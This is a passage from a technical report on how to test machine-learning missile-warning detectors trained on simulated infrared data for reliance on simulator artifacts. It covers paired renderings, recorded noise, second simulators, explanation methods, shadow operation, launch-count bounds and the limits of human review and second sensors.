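*All I Hear is Noise* (2026) describes two extreme results from medicine. Liu and colleagues classified recordings of people with and without Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy from the silent segments alone. Haynes and colleagues found that covering the lungs in chest X-rays did not change the accuracy of some COVID-19 classifiers. The lung result is better evidence of reliance because the training images included the lungs. The silence result shows that the recordings contained a cue, but a classifier also trained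 on the speech might not have used it.

Removing the missile from a simulated scene is easy. The main weakness of this test is that a filled or blacked-out patch may be unlike the detector's training images, as Belloni and colleagues' black patches probably were. The missile's light may also remain outside the patch, because the sensor's optics spread it and nearby cloud reflects it. Swapping missiles and backgrounds partly avoids the first problem. The developer puts one missile into many backgrounds and many missiles into one background, then checks whether changing the background or changing the missile alters the detector's output.

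Nebioglu and colleagues' version of this test shows that a detector can fail to use good evidence. One detector was right 75% of the time when they gave it only the edited region of a photograph, but 55% of the time when they gave it the whole photograph, with the same edited region and a restored background.

### Changing one simulator setting

A developer who suspects a particular artifact can test for it most precisely by rendering the same attacks twice and changing only the setting that produces the artifact. Suppose the detector reports 960 of 1,000 missiles when the simulator computes the exhaust at 10 points in the flight and interpolates between them, but only 700 when it computes 100 points. The second version is closer to the physics, so the detector was relying on the coarser interpolation.

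A test that changes one simulator setting must keep everything else the same, including the random numbers. A simulator that draws them in sequence may give every later pixel different noise if the new setting changes the number of draws. Replacing the whole simulator changes many things at once. Particle physicists often compare two standard collision simulators, PYTHIA and HERWIG, which differ both in how quarks and gluons split and in how they then combine into ordinary particles. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026) therefore also uses pairs of samples that vary one of these at a time.

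The number of simulations needed grows with the number of settings. In *The CAMELS-CROCODILE Simulation Suite*, Nagamine, Oku and colleagues (2026) varied 26 settings of a galaxy formation simulator one at a time, keeping the random starting point fixed. This took 101 simulations for each size of simulated region. Running every combination of the same values would take more than 500 quadrillion.

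Changing one setting at a time can miss effects that appear only when two or more settings change together. In the same simulations, changing a single setting altered the clustering of stars and black holes about as much as a new random starting point did, while varying all 26 settings together spread the results far more widely. Similarly, a detector might still work when only the noise is smoother or only the target is centered, but fail when both changes are made.

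One setting can also change several physical quantities. When Nagamine and colleagues varied the total amount of matter, they held the amount of ordinary matter fixed, so its share of the total ranged from about 10% to 49%. For an infrared sensor, a longer exposure collects more light from the missile but also changes the noise. A detector should respond to that change, so the developer has to decide before testing which settings should affect the detector's output.

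### Replacing ideal noise with recorded noise

The developer can also replace the simulator's noise with noise recorded by the real sensor, then retest the same detector. Fewer detections or more false alarms would suggest that the detector relies on the simulator's idealized noise. Recording this noise is cheap, but the sensor must already exist.

A drop in performance on real noise doesn't prove reliance on an artifact, because real noise may be harder for any method. *MLGWSC-1* (2022), a competition between gravitational-wave searches, therefore compared machine-learning searches with an established one. At one false alarm a month, the best machine-learning search could find mergers out to at least 93% of the established search's distance in Gaussian noise, but only to at least 70% in real detector noise. The number of mergers within reach grows with the cube of the distance, so these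 figures correspond to about 80% and 34% as many mergers. Real noise therefore hurt the learned search more than the established one. A missile developer could make the same comparison with a template method.

Noise that only matches the real sensor's statistics may not be enough. Nebioglu and colleagues removed the noise from edited photographs and added artificial noise with a matching spectrum. This lowered one detector's accuracy from 94% to 83%, while restoring the original pixels lowered it to 55%. They attribute the difference to fixed patterns from the camera's sensor and from compression, which the artificial noise lacked. So the developer should add noise recorded from the real sensor rather than noise generated from a formula fitted to those recordings.

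If the developer adds recorded noise only to the attack scenes, the model can learn to identify attacks by the sensor's dead elements and fixed stripes, which are part of the recording. Recordings made with the sensor covered also lack the extra noise that a bright missile produces because its photons arrive at random times.

### Testing on a second simulator

A developer can train a detector on attacks from one simulator and test it on attacks from another. If the detector relies on a trace that only the first simulator leaves, its detection rate should fall. *The Pareto Frontier of Resilient Jet Tagging* (2025) measures a similar effect in particle physics classifiers, as the percentage change in their score between events from two simulators, PYTHIA and HERWIG. The test is expensive for missile warning because someone has to build or obtain the second simulator and write scenarios for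 it.

The best-documented examples come from cosmology, where researchers train networks to estimate the properties of a universe from simulated galaxies. Nagamine and colleagues ran a network trained on the IllustrisTNG simulator, unchanged, on data from their own simulator. The network could not recover the amount of matter or how strongly matter clumps, and its predictions were overconfident. Most of the failures occurred in simulations that contained more galaxies than any in the training set. When the number of galaxies was within the training range, the error in the amount of matter was only 1.5 times as large as on IllustrisTNG.

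A detector that fails on a second simulator may have met situations it never saw in training, rather than having learned an artifact of the first simulator. *Cosmology with one galaxy?* (2022) reported a similar failure between two simulators. Either explanation seemed possible at first, but the paper then found that the simulators produced galaxies with very different properties. Developers of missile detectors should first compare the ranges of brightness, speed and salvo size in the two simulators, then score the detector separately on the attacks from the second simulator that fall within the first one's ranges.

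Success on a second simulator can also be misleading. *The CAMELS project* (2023) tested a network that had correctly estimated the amount of matter and its clumping on both its training simulator and a second one. On a third simulator, it still estimated the amount of matter correctly but failed on clumping. The third simulator's maps of matter looked more like the training maps than the second simulator's did, so visual similarity would have predicted the wrong result.

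Two simulators with different names may also share much of their content. Nagamine and colleagues point out that two of the three main programs in their field descend from the same older code. All three model galactic winds similarly, and their builders tuned them to match similar observations. Climate researchers have the same problem. *ClimateSet* (2023) notes that climate models from different institutes can use the same atmospheric model. Jewson and Hawkins argue in *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty* (2009) that because climate models share defects, the spread of their predictions probably understates the real uncertainty.

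Infrared simulators also share parts. The developer's paper, *The coupling of MATISSE and the SE-WORKBENCH*, says the French simulator SE-WORKBENCH uses MODTRAN, the standard code mentioned earlier, to model the atmosphere. *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis* (2024) describes another simulator that does the same. Sharing can matter a great deal because a few parts can cause most of a simulator's error. *Validation of DIRSIG, an infrared synthetic scene generation model* traced most of that simulator's error to two programs, one that predicts object temperatures and one that calculates how radiation travels through the air.

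Even separately written simulators may use the same tables of how strongly gases absorb light. The same people may also write the scenarios for both and reuse the same launch sites and timings. If a second simulator shared the artifact in the earlier worked example, the detector that used *s* + 3*a* would report 99.9% of that simulator's missiles, although it misses nearly all real ones.

A more independent test could use a different simulator or a different atmosphere code. *Signature modelling and radiometric rendering equations* compares three infrared simulators from different institutions: DIRSIG, OSMOSIS from the Belgian Royal Military Academy, and OSSIM from South Africa. SE-WORKBENCH's developers were considering a second atmosphere code, MATISSE. With both codes installed, a user could switch between them and keep the rest of the scene the same. This would take less work than building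 another simulator, and the results would be easier to interpret.

### Heatmaps, concept probes and clustering

All these tests require the developer to choose what to change. Explanation methods examine the detector itself, so they might reveal an artifact that nobody thought to test for.

A saliency map, or heatmap, marks the parts of an input that most influenced a decision. Layer-wise relevance propagation, one method of making such a map, starts with the network's output and divides it among the units in the layer below according to how much each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until every pixel has a share, and the shares add up to the original output.

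In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) applied this method to a classifier that recognized horses in a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The heatmaps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a watermark naming their source. When the researchers cut out the watermark, the classifier became much less likely to label the picture "horse". When they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the label changed from "car" to "horse". A deep network trained on the same collection relied on the horse and rider instead, although both models had excellent test scores.

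Checking thousands of heatmaps by eye is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also sorted them automatically into groups of similar maps. This revealed four ways of recognizing a horse: by the animal and its rider, by the watermark in upright pictures, by the watermark in wide pictures, and by hurdles. It also revealed a shortcut they had missed when inspecting the deep network's maps by hand. The network partly recognized airplanes by the padding that software had added to make the pictures square, which for airplanes was usually plain blue sky. A missile detector that receives padded patches near the edge of a sensor's view could learn a similar shortcut.

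Clustering works less well when few examples lack the shortcut. Delzer and Bender (2026) found in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* that clustering performed poorly with complex features and very small minority groups. If every attack in a training set is simulated, there is no minority group, and the heatmaps of all the attacks may fall into one cluster.

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether an auditor can use model explanations to find a shortcut they don't already suspect. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class of images, trained models that relied on it, and compared their explanations with those of normal models. On X-rays of children's hands, heatmaps highlighted the tag in tagged images, even for models that didn't rely on it. The maps' similarity to a perfect map of the tag was 0.65 to 0.81 for models that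 relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 for models that didn't. The blurred background is more like a simulator artifact than the tag is, and none of the heatmap methods reliably revealed it.

A concept probe measures how much a model's answer depends on a concept that the auditor names and illustrates with examples. The probe in this study detected reliance on the tag and the stripes when the auditors asked about them, but not on the blur. When they asked only about ordinary medical concepts, defective and normal models gave similar results.

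Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Participants who had not been warned about a shortcut gave the defective model a median rating of 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of the explanations. The explanations made them more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. After a warning, only the group with the concept probe rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

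This evidence covers only images, and Adebayo and colleagues say that their findings may not extend to data such as time series. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. *RoentMod* (2025) mentions another problem, that some heatmaps barely change when researchers replace a model's learned weights with random ones. Such maps show edges in the picture rather than anything the model learned.

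A heatmap method that passes that check may still do little to identify a model's errors. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and examined 303,768 decisions by each, across that hospital and others in California and Vietnam. Their main heatmap method depended on the learned weights, as the check requires. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and tested whether this helped to identify wrong answers. Adding this measure to the networks' confidence raised the error-detection score by at most 0.011, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. For one network, concentrated maps went with slightly more errors at the first hospital but fewer in Vietnam, so a rule learned at the first hospital made error detection worse in Vietnam.

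### Searching for unknown shortcuts

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 help auditors look for shortcuts without naming candidates in advance. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) match each component of a network to concepts in a second model that links images and text. An auditor can then search for components that respond to something irrelevant and find the training images responsible. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) recommends sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. It argues that they are useful for finding new concepts, but accepts that other methods do better when the auditor already knows the concept.

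*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) automates the next step. It looks for concepts that a network uses to recognize a class but that rarely appear with that class in unbiased data. It found that a widely used image network relied on graffiti to recognize freight cars and bird feeders to recognize hummingbirds, which matched earlier findings by people. *UNBOX* (2026) needs only a classifier's output probabilities, and found that one classifier recognized daisies partly by the vegetation behind them. This method could suit an outside auditor who is allowed to query a classified detector but not to examine its weights or training data.

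These successes involve shortcuts that have names. *SPELUNKA* (2026), for example, builds its list of possible shortcuts from automatic image captions. No caption would mention noise that is 1% too strong or a corner in the brightness curve at 50 kilometers. Sparse autoencoders have less of this problem because they don't start from words, but someone still has to interpret the features they find.

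*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) uses the data most similar to a missile's brightness curve. Its method extracts the moments of a recording that explain each decision and looks for what they have in common. The method also relies on captions, but the extraction step would work on infrared data. If the decisive moment in most simulated launches came at the altitude where the simulator changes plume codes, an engineer would know to investigate that change.

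A model may not rely on every pattern found in its data. *UNMASK* (2026), which examines text classifiers, therefore first finds features linked to a label, then tests which of them the model relies on. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested for reliance by pasting the watermark onto the car, and a missile developer could do so by changing one simulator setting and comparing the model's outputs.

### Why confidence and alarms can fail

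When a real missile lacks the artifact, a detector may be almost certain that no missile is present, rather than unsure. In the earlier worked example, a real missile has an average score *s* + 3*a* of −8, which the detector converts to odds of *e*⁻¹⁶, or about one in nine million, that a missile is present.

An out-of-distribution alarm is meant to catch inputs unlike the training data, but the typical real missile in this example has the same value of *a* as the training background and differs only in *s*, by two standard deviations. About 14% of ordinary background scenes are at least that far from the background's average, so an alarm sensitive enough to catch the typical real missile would also go off for those scenes.

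Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* why methods for flagging unfamiliar inputs can fail. Some measure whether a network's choice of label is uncertain, and others measure whether its internal representation of an input is unusual. Neither kind measures whether the input comes from a new source. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A method based on internal representations scored 0.537 at telling the dogs from familiar images, where guessing scores 0.5, because training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. Larger networks, groups of networks and training on sample outliers did not remove the problem.

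Shortcuts make such alarms worse at catching unfamiliar inputs. Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained networks to separate waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where the background usually matched the bird. When shown scenes with no bird, the networks classified 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds. An alarm set to accept 95% of familiar pictures also accepted 60% of the empty scenes when bird and background had been unrelated in training, and 74% when they had matched 90% of the time. In a test with an intermediate match, the best of five alarms still accepted 58%. The failure is common but not inevitable, since the same alarm accepted only 4% in a test on colored digits.

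Confidence is still worth recording, though it is far from a safeguard. In Chapagai and colleagues' study, it identified errors better than the heatmaps did in most comparisons. Keeping only the more confident half of one network's positive findings in Vietnam reduced the share that was wrong from 57% to 42%.

Their study also shows that a decision threshold can fail even when the detector still ranks cases well. At the California hospital, one network still ranked patients with fluid in the lungs well above most others. But with the threshold from the first hospital, it flagged only 0.8% of them, down from 42%. A threshold chosen on simulated attacks could similarly miss real missiles that the detector ranks above the background. Real quiet recordings can be used to set the false alarm rate, but not to measure how many missiles score above the resulting threshold.

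### The order of the tests

Cheap tests that can reject a detector outright should come first, and tests whose failures are hard to interpret should come last:

1. List the code, physics tables, sensors and scenario authors behind each source of data. This takes only paperwork, and it shows which later comparisons are between truly different sources.
2. Run the sham injections, restore the original backgrounds, and remove or swap the targets. These measure reliance directly and need no retraining. A detector that reports 38% of sham injections should go back for retraining, with sham injections among its quiet examples.
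3. Train the source classifier and use the explanation methods to collect further suspects.
4. Test each suspect with recorded noise or with paired renderings that change one setting.
5. Test on a second simulator. By this stage the developer has removed the known artifacts, so a failure has fewer possible causes.

After each correction, the developer should repeat the earlier tests, because the network can switch to another cue. Jacobs and colleagues' network did this when they altered the bytes it had used at first. It also helps to withhold one simulator or one sensor's recordings from everyone who adjusts the detector, because they may otherwise tune it to pass the tests.

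These tests all compare data that contain an artifact with data that don't, so they can't find an artifact present in every available source. Suppose all the plume codes make the exhaust particles too hot, as Pearce suspected of one code. The second simulator would have the same error as the first. A sham injection contains no exhaust, and using recorded noise doesn't change the color of the simulated exhaust. A detector that had learned the wrong ratio between two infrared bands could therefore pass every test. Exposing that error would take data from real exhaust, such as a recording of an ordinary launch, used the way the physicists used their control decay.

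## What operating systems and real launches can show

Missile-warning satellites record real rocket exhaust every day, so operational systems can supply the measured data that simulators lack. At least one operational system now uses machine learning, according to the company that built it.

### Fielded systems, trials and plans

The U.S. Space Force accepted that system's software on September 23, 2025, for the 11th Space Warning Squadron at Buckley. The software is part of FORGE, a program to modernize the ground systems that process data from infrared warning satellites. The contractor, SciTec (2025), advertised "AI/ML throughout the stack" and said the new processing makes the system more sensitive to stealthy threats. Space Systems Command, which acquired the software for the Space Force, did not mention AI or machine learning when it announced the delivery.

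The two announcements are compatible, but neither describes the training data or makes clear what the models do. A network might identify missiles itself, or it might only clean up the image before an ordinary threshold is applied to detect them. A network that only cleans up the image could still fail because of a simulator artifact, by removing a dim missile that looks unlike the simulated ones.

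American satellites were already using automated recognition of infrared signatures in the 1970s, according to *On the Precipice*, a report by Hays (2026) for the Federation of American Scientists. Hays describes newer work mostly as exploratory. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with using AI to pick out missile trajectories in clutter, and others are exploring whether AI can separate real threats from space debris and solar reflections.

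Other projects may or may not use trained models. Reim reports in *LM To Prototype New Algorithms For OPIR Missile Tracking Satellites* that Lockheed Martin received a $5.2 million contract to prototype algorithms that identify missile types from infrared satellite data. Engineers could do this with hand-written templates. The Star's *China deploys prototype of missile defence system with planet-wide coverage* (2025) reports that a team at the Nanjing Research Institute of Electronics Technology developed a prototype "big data platform" for early warning, and that the Chinese military has deployed it. Such a platform does not necessarily contain a trained classifier.

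*Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes the most ambitious public plan, a request from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit for software that would combine video, satellite images, radar and intelligence reports. The unit wants results within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. The software should produce "confidence-scored alerts" for human analysts or automated systems. Bidders should show that it is faster and more accurate than existing systems, but Peck does not mention any requirement to show this on real launches.

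Hays finds that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command. General Anthony Cotton, then head of U.S. Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2025 that a human would stay in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. His statement does not rule out a trained model earlier in the chain, where it could determine what the human sees. SIPRI (2024), the Stockholm peace research institute, described military adoption of advanced AI as being at a relatively early stage and listed a lack of good data among the obstacles.

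These statements and reports contain no case of a warning model failing because of a simulator artifact. This absence is weak evidence that such failures are rare, because the tests that would reveal them are mostly secret. Hays names proprietary systems and excessive compartmentalization as barriers to accountability.

### The Air Force trial of 2021

The closest public case is a trial of an experimental target-recognition program. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described it in 2021, as reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program performed well when it had to find one surface-to-surface missile that its sensor viewed at a slant. It then had to find several missiles in data from a different sensor that looked almost straight down. Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the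 time", although its own estimate of its accuracy was 90%.

Simpson blamed the training data but did not say it came from a simulator. The article describes synthetic training data as a growing practice among researchers but does not say it was used in this trial. The program was also built for targeting, so it may have been meant to detect missiles on the ground rather than in flight.

The account is better evidence of a change in conditions than of a shortcut. Simpson did not identify a feature that predicted the right answer in training and later stopped doing so. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed together. Each had two values, making eight possible combinations, but Simpson described results for only two. Testing the first sensor on several missiles at the original angle, for example, would have shown whether the number of missiles mattered by itself.

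A change of angle can cause a drop this large without any simulator, so a result like Simpson's can be explained without an artifact. In Shaya's radar experiment, a network trained on real images at 15 degrees and tested on real images at 60 degrees was right 22.4% of the time. The scores are not directly comparable, because that network had to choose among 40 vehicle types.

The figures are rough. If the second test had 20 images and the program got five right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 49%. "Confident 90 percent of the time" could mean that its average confidence was 90%, or that it was confident about nine answers in ten. Either way, users had little warning that its answers had become unreliable. A system that issues alerts with confidence scores would have the same problem if its developers had checked the scores only on simulated data.

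A later Military Times article says the program scored about 25% "in real conditions". The original account doesn't say that, and the change makes it sound as if the program worked in simulation but failed in reality. The story of the tanks and the weather probably grew through similar small changes.

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

Two famous false alarms are also poor examples of this problem, because neither involved a trained classifier. On November 9, 1979, exercise data showing a large Soviet missile attack appeared on the live displays at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. Officers checked with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected no launches, and concluded that the alarm was false.

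Exercise data can fool a person because it looks like an attack. It can also fool a model trained on simulated attacks because it may contain the same artifacts as the training data. In the earlier worked example, the detector that uses *s* + 3*a* puts the odds that a typical simulated missile is a missile at about 485 million to one in favor. For a typical real missile, it puts them at about nine million to one against. If someone accidentally fed this detector exercise data with the same artifacts, it would assign far higher odds of a missile to the exercise than to a real attack.

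The risk depends on where the model gets its data. The simulated data in the 1979 incident entered the system after the sensors, so a model that read only a satellite's own signal would not have received it. A model that combines many feeds would be more exposed. Labeling exercise data helps people and ordinary software reject it, but a developer who trains a model on labeled exercises must remove the label first, or the model could learn that the label means an attack.

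The second alarm came from a sensor on September 26, 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. According to DW, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the system's command center. He judged the report false. Historians usually attribute the error to sunlight reflected from high clouds, a background that the system's designers had not handled properly.

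A trained model could make the same mistake if its simulator never produced that kind of reflection. This would be a gap in the training data rather than a simulator artifact, and a developer could fix it by adding real recordings of sunlit clouds.

Petrov later explained that he had expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. That expectation is a scenario convention, and in 1983 it led to the right answer. A model that had learned to associate attacks with large salvos would also have classified the alarm as false, but it would misclassify a real five-missile attack for the same reason.

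### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, a developer runs a new model on live sensor data and records its output, but nobody acts on it. The existing system still issues the warnings. Later, the developer compares the recorded output with what happened.

Hiding the model's output from the crew protects the comparison as well as the mission. If operators saw the output, it could influence which events they logged as launches, and the developer would then be grading the model partly against its own output.

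Shadow operation measures false alarms well, because almost all live data contain no attack. It should last at least a year, since the sun's angle and the weather change with the seasons. The 1983 alarm depended on a particular alignment of the sun, the clouds and the satellite, which a few weeks of testing could easily have missed.

Years without an attack can't show how many attacks the model would miss, because a program that never reported anything would have a perfect record over the same period. Ordinary launches provide some of the missing information and would quickly expose the worst artifact problems. The detector that uses *s* + 3*a* reports only about one real missile in 175. Crews at Buckley see six to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift, so the developer would probably discover the problem on the first day if someone compared the detector's reports with the list of launches.

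The list of launches has to come from a source other than the existing system. Suppose there are 1,000 launches, the existing system reports 950 of them, and the new model reports 940 of those 950. Measured against the existing system's reports, the model appears to detect about 99% of launches. If it also misses the 50 that the existing system missed, it detects only 94%, and the comparison doesn't show this. Radar tracks and public announcements of space launches can identify some of the missed launches.

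The developer can learn more from each launch by recording the model's score as well as whether it raised an alarm. For every real launch, the developer simulates the same missile rising from the same place in the same weather, then compares the two scores. This comparison serves the same purpose as the physicists' control decay. In the worked example, the simulated missile would score about 10 and the real one about −8, with a standard deviation of about 3.2, so a single launch would reveal the problem.

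A subtler reliance on artifacts takes more real launches to detect. If an artifact raised the simulated scores by only half a standard deviation, the developer would need about 32 real launches for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A difference would show that the detection rate measured on simulated missiles does not apply to real ones. It would not prove that an artifact was the cause, because the developer might have simulated the wrong weather or trajectory.

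### How many launches are enough

Suppose a model has detected all *n* real launches. Its miss rate might still be above zero, because a model that misses one missile in 100 will usually detect the first ten. If the true miss rate is *p* and the launches are independent, the probability of no misses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the largest *p* for which this probability is at least 5%, which is approximately 3/*n*.

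For 300 launches, 3/*n* is 1%. A model with a true miss rate of 1% would detect 300 missiles in a row only about 4.9% of the time. To show a miss rate below 1%, a developer therefore needs about 300 launches without a miss. If the model misses one, the developer needs about 470 launches.

| Launches, all detected | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
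| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

At six to 20 missiles per shift, 300 launches would take 15 to 50 shifts, so the number of launches is not the main obstacle. But most launches are of common missile types, and a result for one type may not apply to another. If a new missile has flown only five times and the model detected every launch, its true miss rate for that missile could still be 45%.

By the same formula, a year without false alarms is compatible with a true rate of up to about three a year.

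The launches must also be independent, which is rarely true of missiles fired together. *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026), a Space Force profile of a warning officer, reports that the officer's team tracked nearly 200 missiles when Iran attacked Israel in October 2024. If a model had detected all of them, the formula would put its miss rate below about 1.5%. But the missiles were launched on the same day in similar weather, and many were probably of the same types.

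Statisticians can correct for this using the correlation between the results for two missiles in the same group. For 200 missiles and a correlation of 0.1, the barrage contains about as much information as 200/(1 + 199 × 0.1), or roughly ten, independent launches. The bound rises from 1.5% to about 26%. If the missiles were so similar that the model would detect all or none of them, the barrage would count as one launch and the bound would be 95%.

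The bound applies only to the software version that was running at the time, and that version may soon be replaced. SciTec says that it can now deliver improvements continuously to the system in operation. In *Space Force and Air Force Leaders Discuss Missile Defense Strategy Amid Growing* (Davis, 2025), the director of the Missile Defense Agency said that during a crisis the agency cut the time needed to send new software to the field to less than a week. Fast updates are valuable, but a retrained model needs its own operating record, because D'Amour and colleagues found that even retraining with a different random seed can change how a model behaves on unfamiliar data.

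The developer can shorten the wait by running the new version on recordings of old launches. But once the developer uses scores on those recordings to choose between versions, the recordings become part of the training process, and only new launches can provide an independent test.

### Why one launch is not a salvo

A model could detect thousands of single launches and still fail in a large attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning* describes missile launches as typically happening one at a time. Since test launches usually come from a few known ranges, a model could also learn the terrain there, much as the MSTAR networks learned the grass around each tank. An attack could come from silos, trucks or submarines in places where the sensor has never recorded a launch.

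Some failures would appear only when several missiles fly together, so single launches would not reveal them. Many programs rescale an image so that its brightest point has a value of 1. Suppose a missile is 50 counts brighter than the background and the model reports anything above 0.2. If the missile is alone, it has a value of 1 and the model detects it. If another missile in the same image is 500 counts brighter than the background, the first one falls to 0.1 and the model misses it.

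Missiles that rise close together can also blur into one spot. According to the Defense Innovation Unit's request, existing tools have difficulty distinguishing closely spaced objects. If a simulator draws each plume separately and adds them together, the plumes in its salvos may be easier to tell apart than those in real ones, and a model could learn to count missiles in a way that works only on the simulator's images.

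Real salvos have become more common. In April 2024, Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles, 30 cruise missiles and 170 drones at Israel. According to Davis, Lieutenant General Doug Schiess later said the American warning system had done as well as it could, but that this "wasn't good enough" because of delays. The director of the Missile Defense Agency added that the attack was larger than missile defense systems were originally designed to handle. The barrage exposed weaknesses in systems that had handled single launches for decades.

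The Space Force then built new training scenarios for its crews from the April data. April's attack had mixed slow drones with fast missiles. The next attack, in October, consisted almost entirely of ballistic missiles launched from multiple locations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Even Better’*. The crews did better than in April and credited their training. People can often apply a lesson from one attack to a somewhat different one. A model retrained on the April data might instead have learned to treat the mixture of drones and missiles as a sign of an attack.

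SatNews' *Guardians in the Kill Chain* (2026) reports that Iran fired ballistic missiles at American bases across the Middle East in 2026, and these launches presumably produced more recordings. Developers with access to them no longer have to simulate every salvo. They could train a model on one barrage and test it on another, which would be much harder for the model than a test on random missiles held out from the same night.

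These attacks still differ from a nuclear attack on the United States. The missiles had shorter ranges than intercontinental missiles, their engines generally burn for less time, and they all came from one country. Good performance on these attacks would be strong evidence that a model can handle several real plumes at once, but weaker evidence that it would recognize a Russian or Chinese salvo.

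### Whether human review contains the failure

People who trust human review can point to how warning crews work. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, when the system reports a possible missile, an operator checks its trajectory and a second experienced operator confirms it. Hays describes human checks at every critical point in American nuclear command. In 1979 and 1983, people rejected false alarms that warning systems had reported as real attacks.

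Limiting AI to narrow jobs could also make its answers easier for people to check. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Cropsey, an official responsible for the Air Force's future battle network, argues that operators can second-guess a model if its task is narrow enough that they know roughly what the answer should look like. This is plausible for a single launch, which crews see every day, but less convincing for a massive nuclear attack, since nobody has ever seen one.

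The main weakness of human review is that crews review only alerts, so they have nothing to review when the model misses a missile. The older system could keep running beside the model so that a crew could examine every disagreement, but this would bring back many of the false alarms the model was supposed to remove. In the worked example, the detector that uses only the signature raises about 1,370 false alarms a day, so the crew would have to examine a disagreement almost every minute and would probably start to ignore them.

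Even when there is an alert, speed makes it harder to review. SIPRI (2025) warns that pressure to react faster may increase the risk of miscalculation and error. Hays worries that automation could leave too little time to check a first report against other sensors, and compares this with the American cruiser *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. During the 2024 barrages, crews faced missile after missile, and before the October attack they shortened their reporting procedure because there was no time for the full script.

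Governments broadly agree that humans should control nuclear decisions, but SIPRI finds no consensus on what that control means in practice. Another SIPRI paper argues that the discussion has to move beyond the idea of a "human in the loop". When a model may have learned a simulator artifact, it matters whether the crew can see the raw sensor data and has time to check it when the model detects nothing.

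### Whether a second sensor contains the failure

The case for a second sensor is stronger, because one can help even if nobody notices the first model's mistake. If an infrared model misses a launch, radar can still detect the missile later, so the country would lose only some of its warning time.

How much this helps depends on the rule for combining the sensors. Requiring both to detect the missile before an alert goes out reduces false alarms, but a miss by either model then blocks a correct warning. If a detection from either sensor is enough, the system misses fewer missiles but raises more false alarms.

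The benefit also depends on whether the models miss the same attacks. Suppose each model misses 10% of real attacks. If the misses are independent, both models will miss the same attack only 1% of the time. Now suppose the developers trained both models on the same simulated scenarios, all with at least 20 missiles, and 9% of real attacks have too few missiles for either model to recognize. If each model misses about another 1% of attacks for reasons of its own, its total miss rate is still 10%, but both models will miss the same attack at least 9% of the time.

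| Rule for an alert | Attacks missed, independent models | Attacks missed, shared scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Both models must report | 19% | 11% |
| Either model is enough | 1% | 9% |

Tests of each model alone would give the same 10% in both columns. With shared scenarios, the second model adds almost no protection against misses. The rule that requires both reports misses fewer attacks with shared scenarios, because the two models more often miss the same attacks, so one model's miss less often blocks the other's correct report.

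Sharing scenarios is a natural way to build such models. An author writes one attack, with its launch sites, timing and trajectories. An infrared simulator computes what the satellite would record, and a radar simulator computes the echoes. Using the same attack for both saves work and is necessary for training a single model that combines the two sensors. A combined model is the extreme case because it gives only one answer, with no second result to compare it against unless another system processes each sensor's data separately.

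Developers could keep the two models partly independent by training them on scenarios written by different people, or by using a hand-written detection rule for one sensor. The rule might be less accurate, but it could not learn a convention from simulated attacks. The people who write it might still build in a convention of their own, as Petrov's expectation of a large attack shows.

Shadow operation can show whether two models miss the same launches. If each misses 10% of launches independently, both should miss about three of 300. If they share most of their misses, as in the example, both would miss about 27. But this test works only for errors that ordinary launches can trigger. If both models had learned that an attack contains at least 20 missiles, the developer would need recordings of small real attacks to discover the error.
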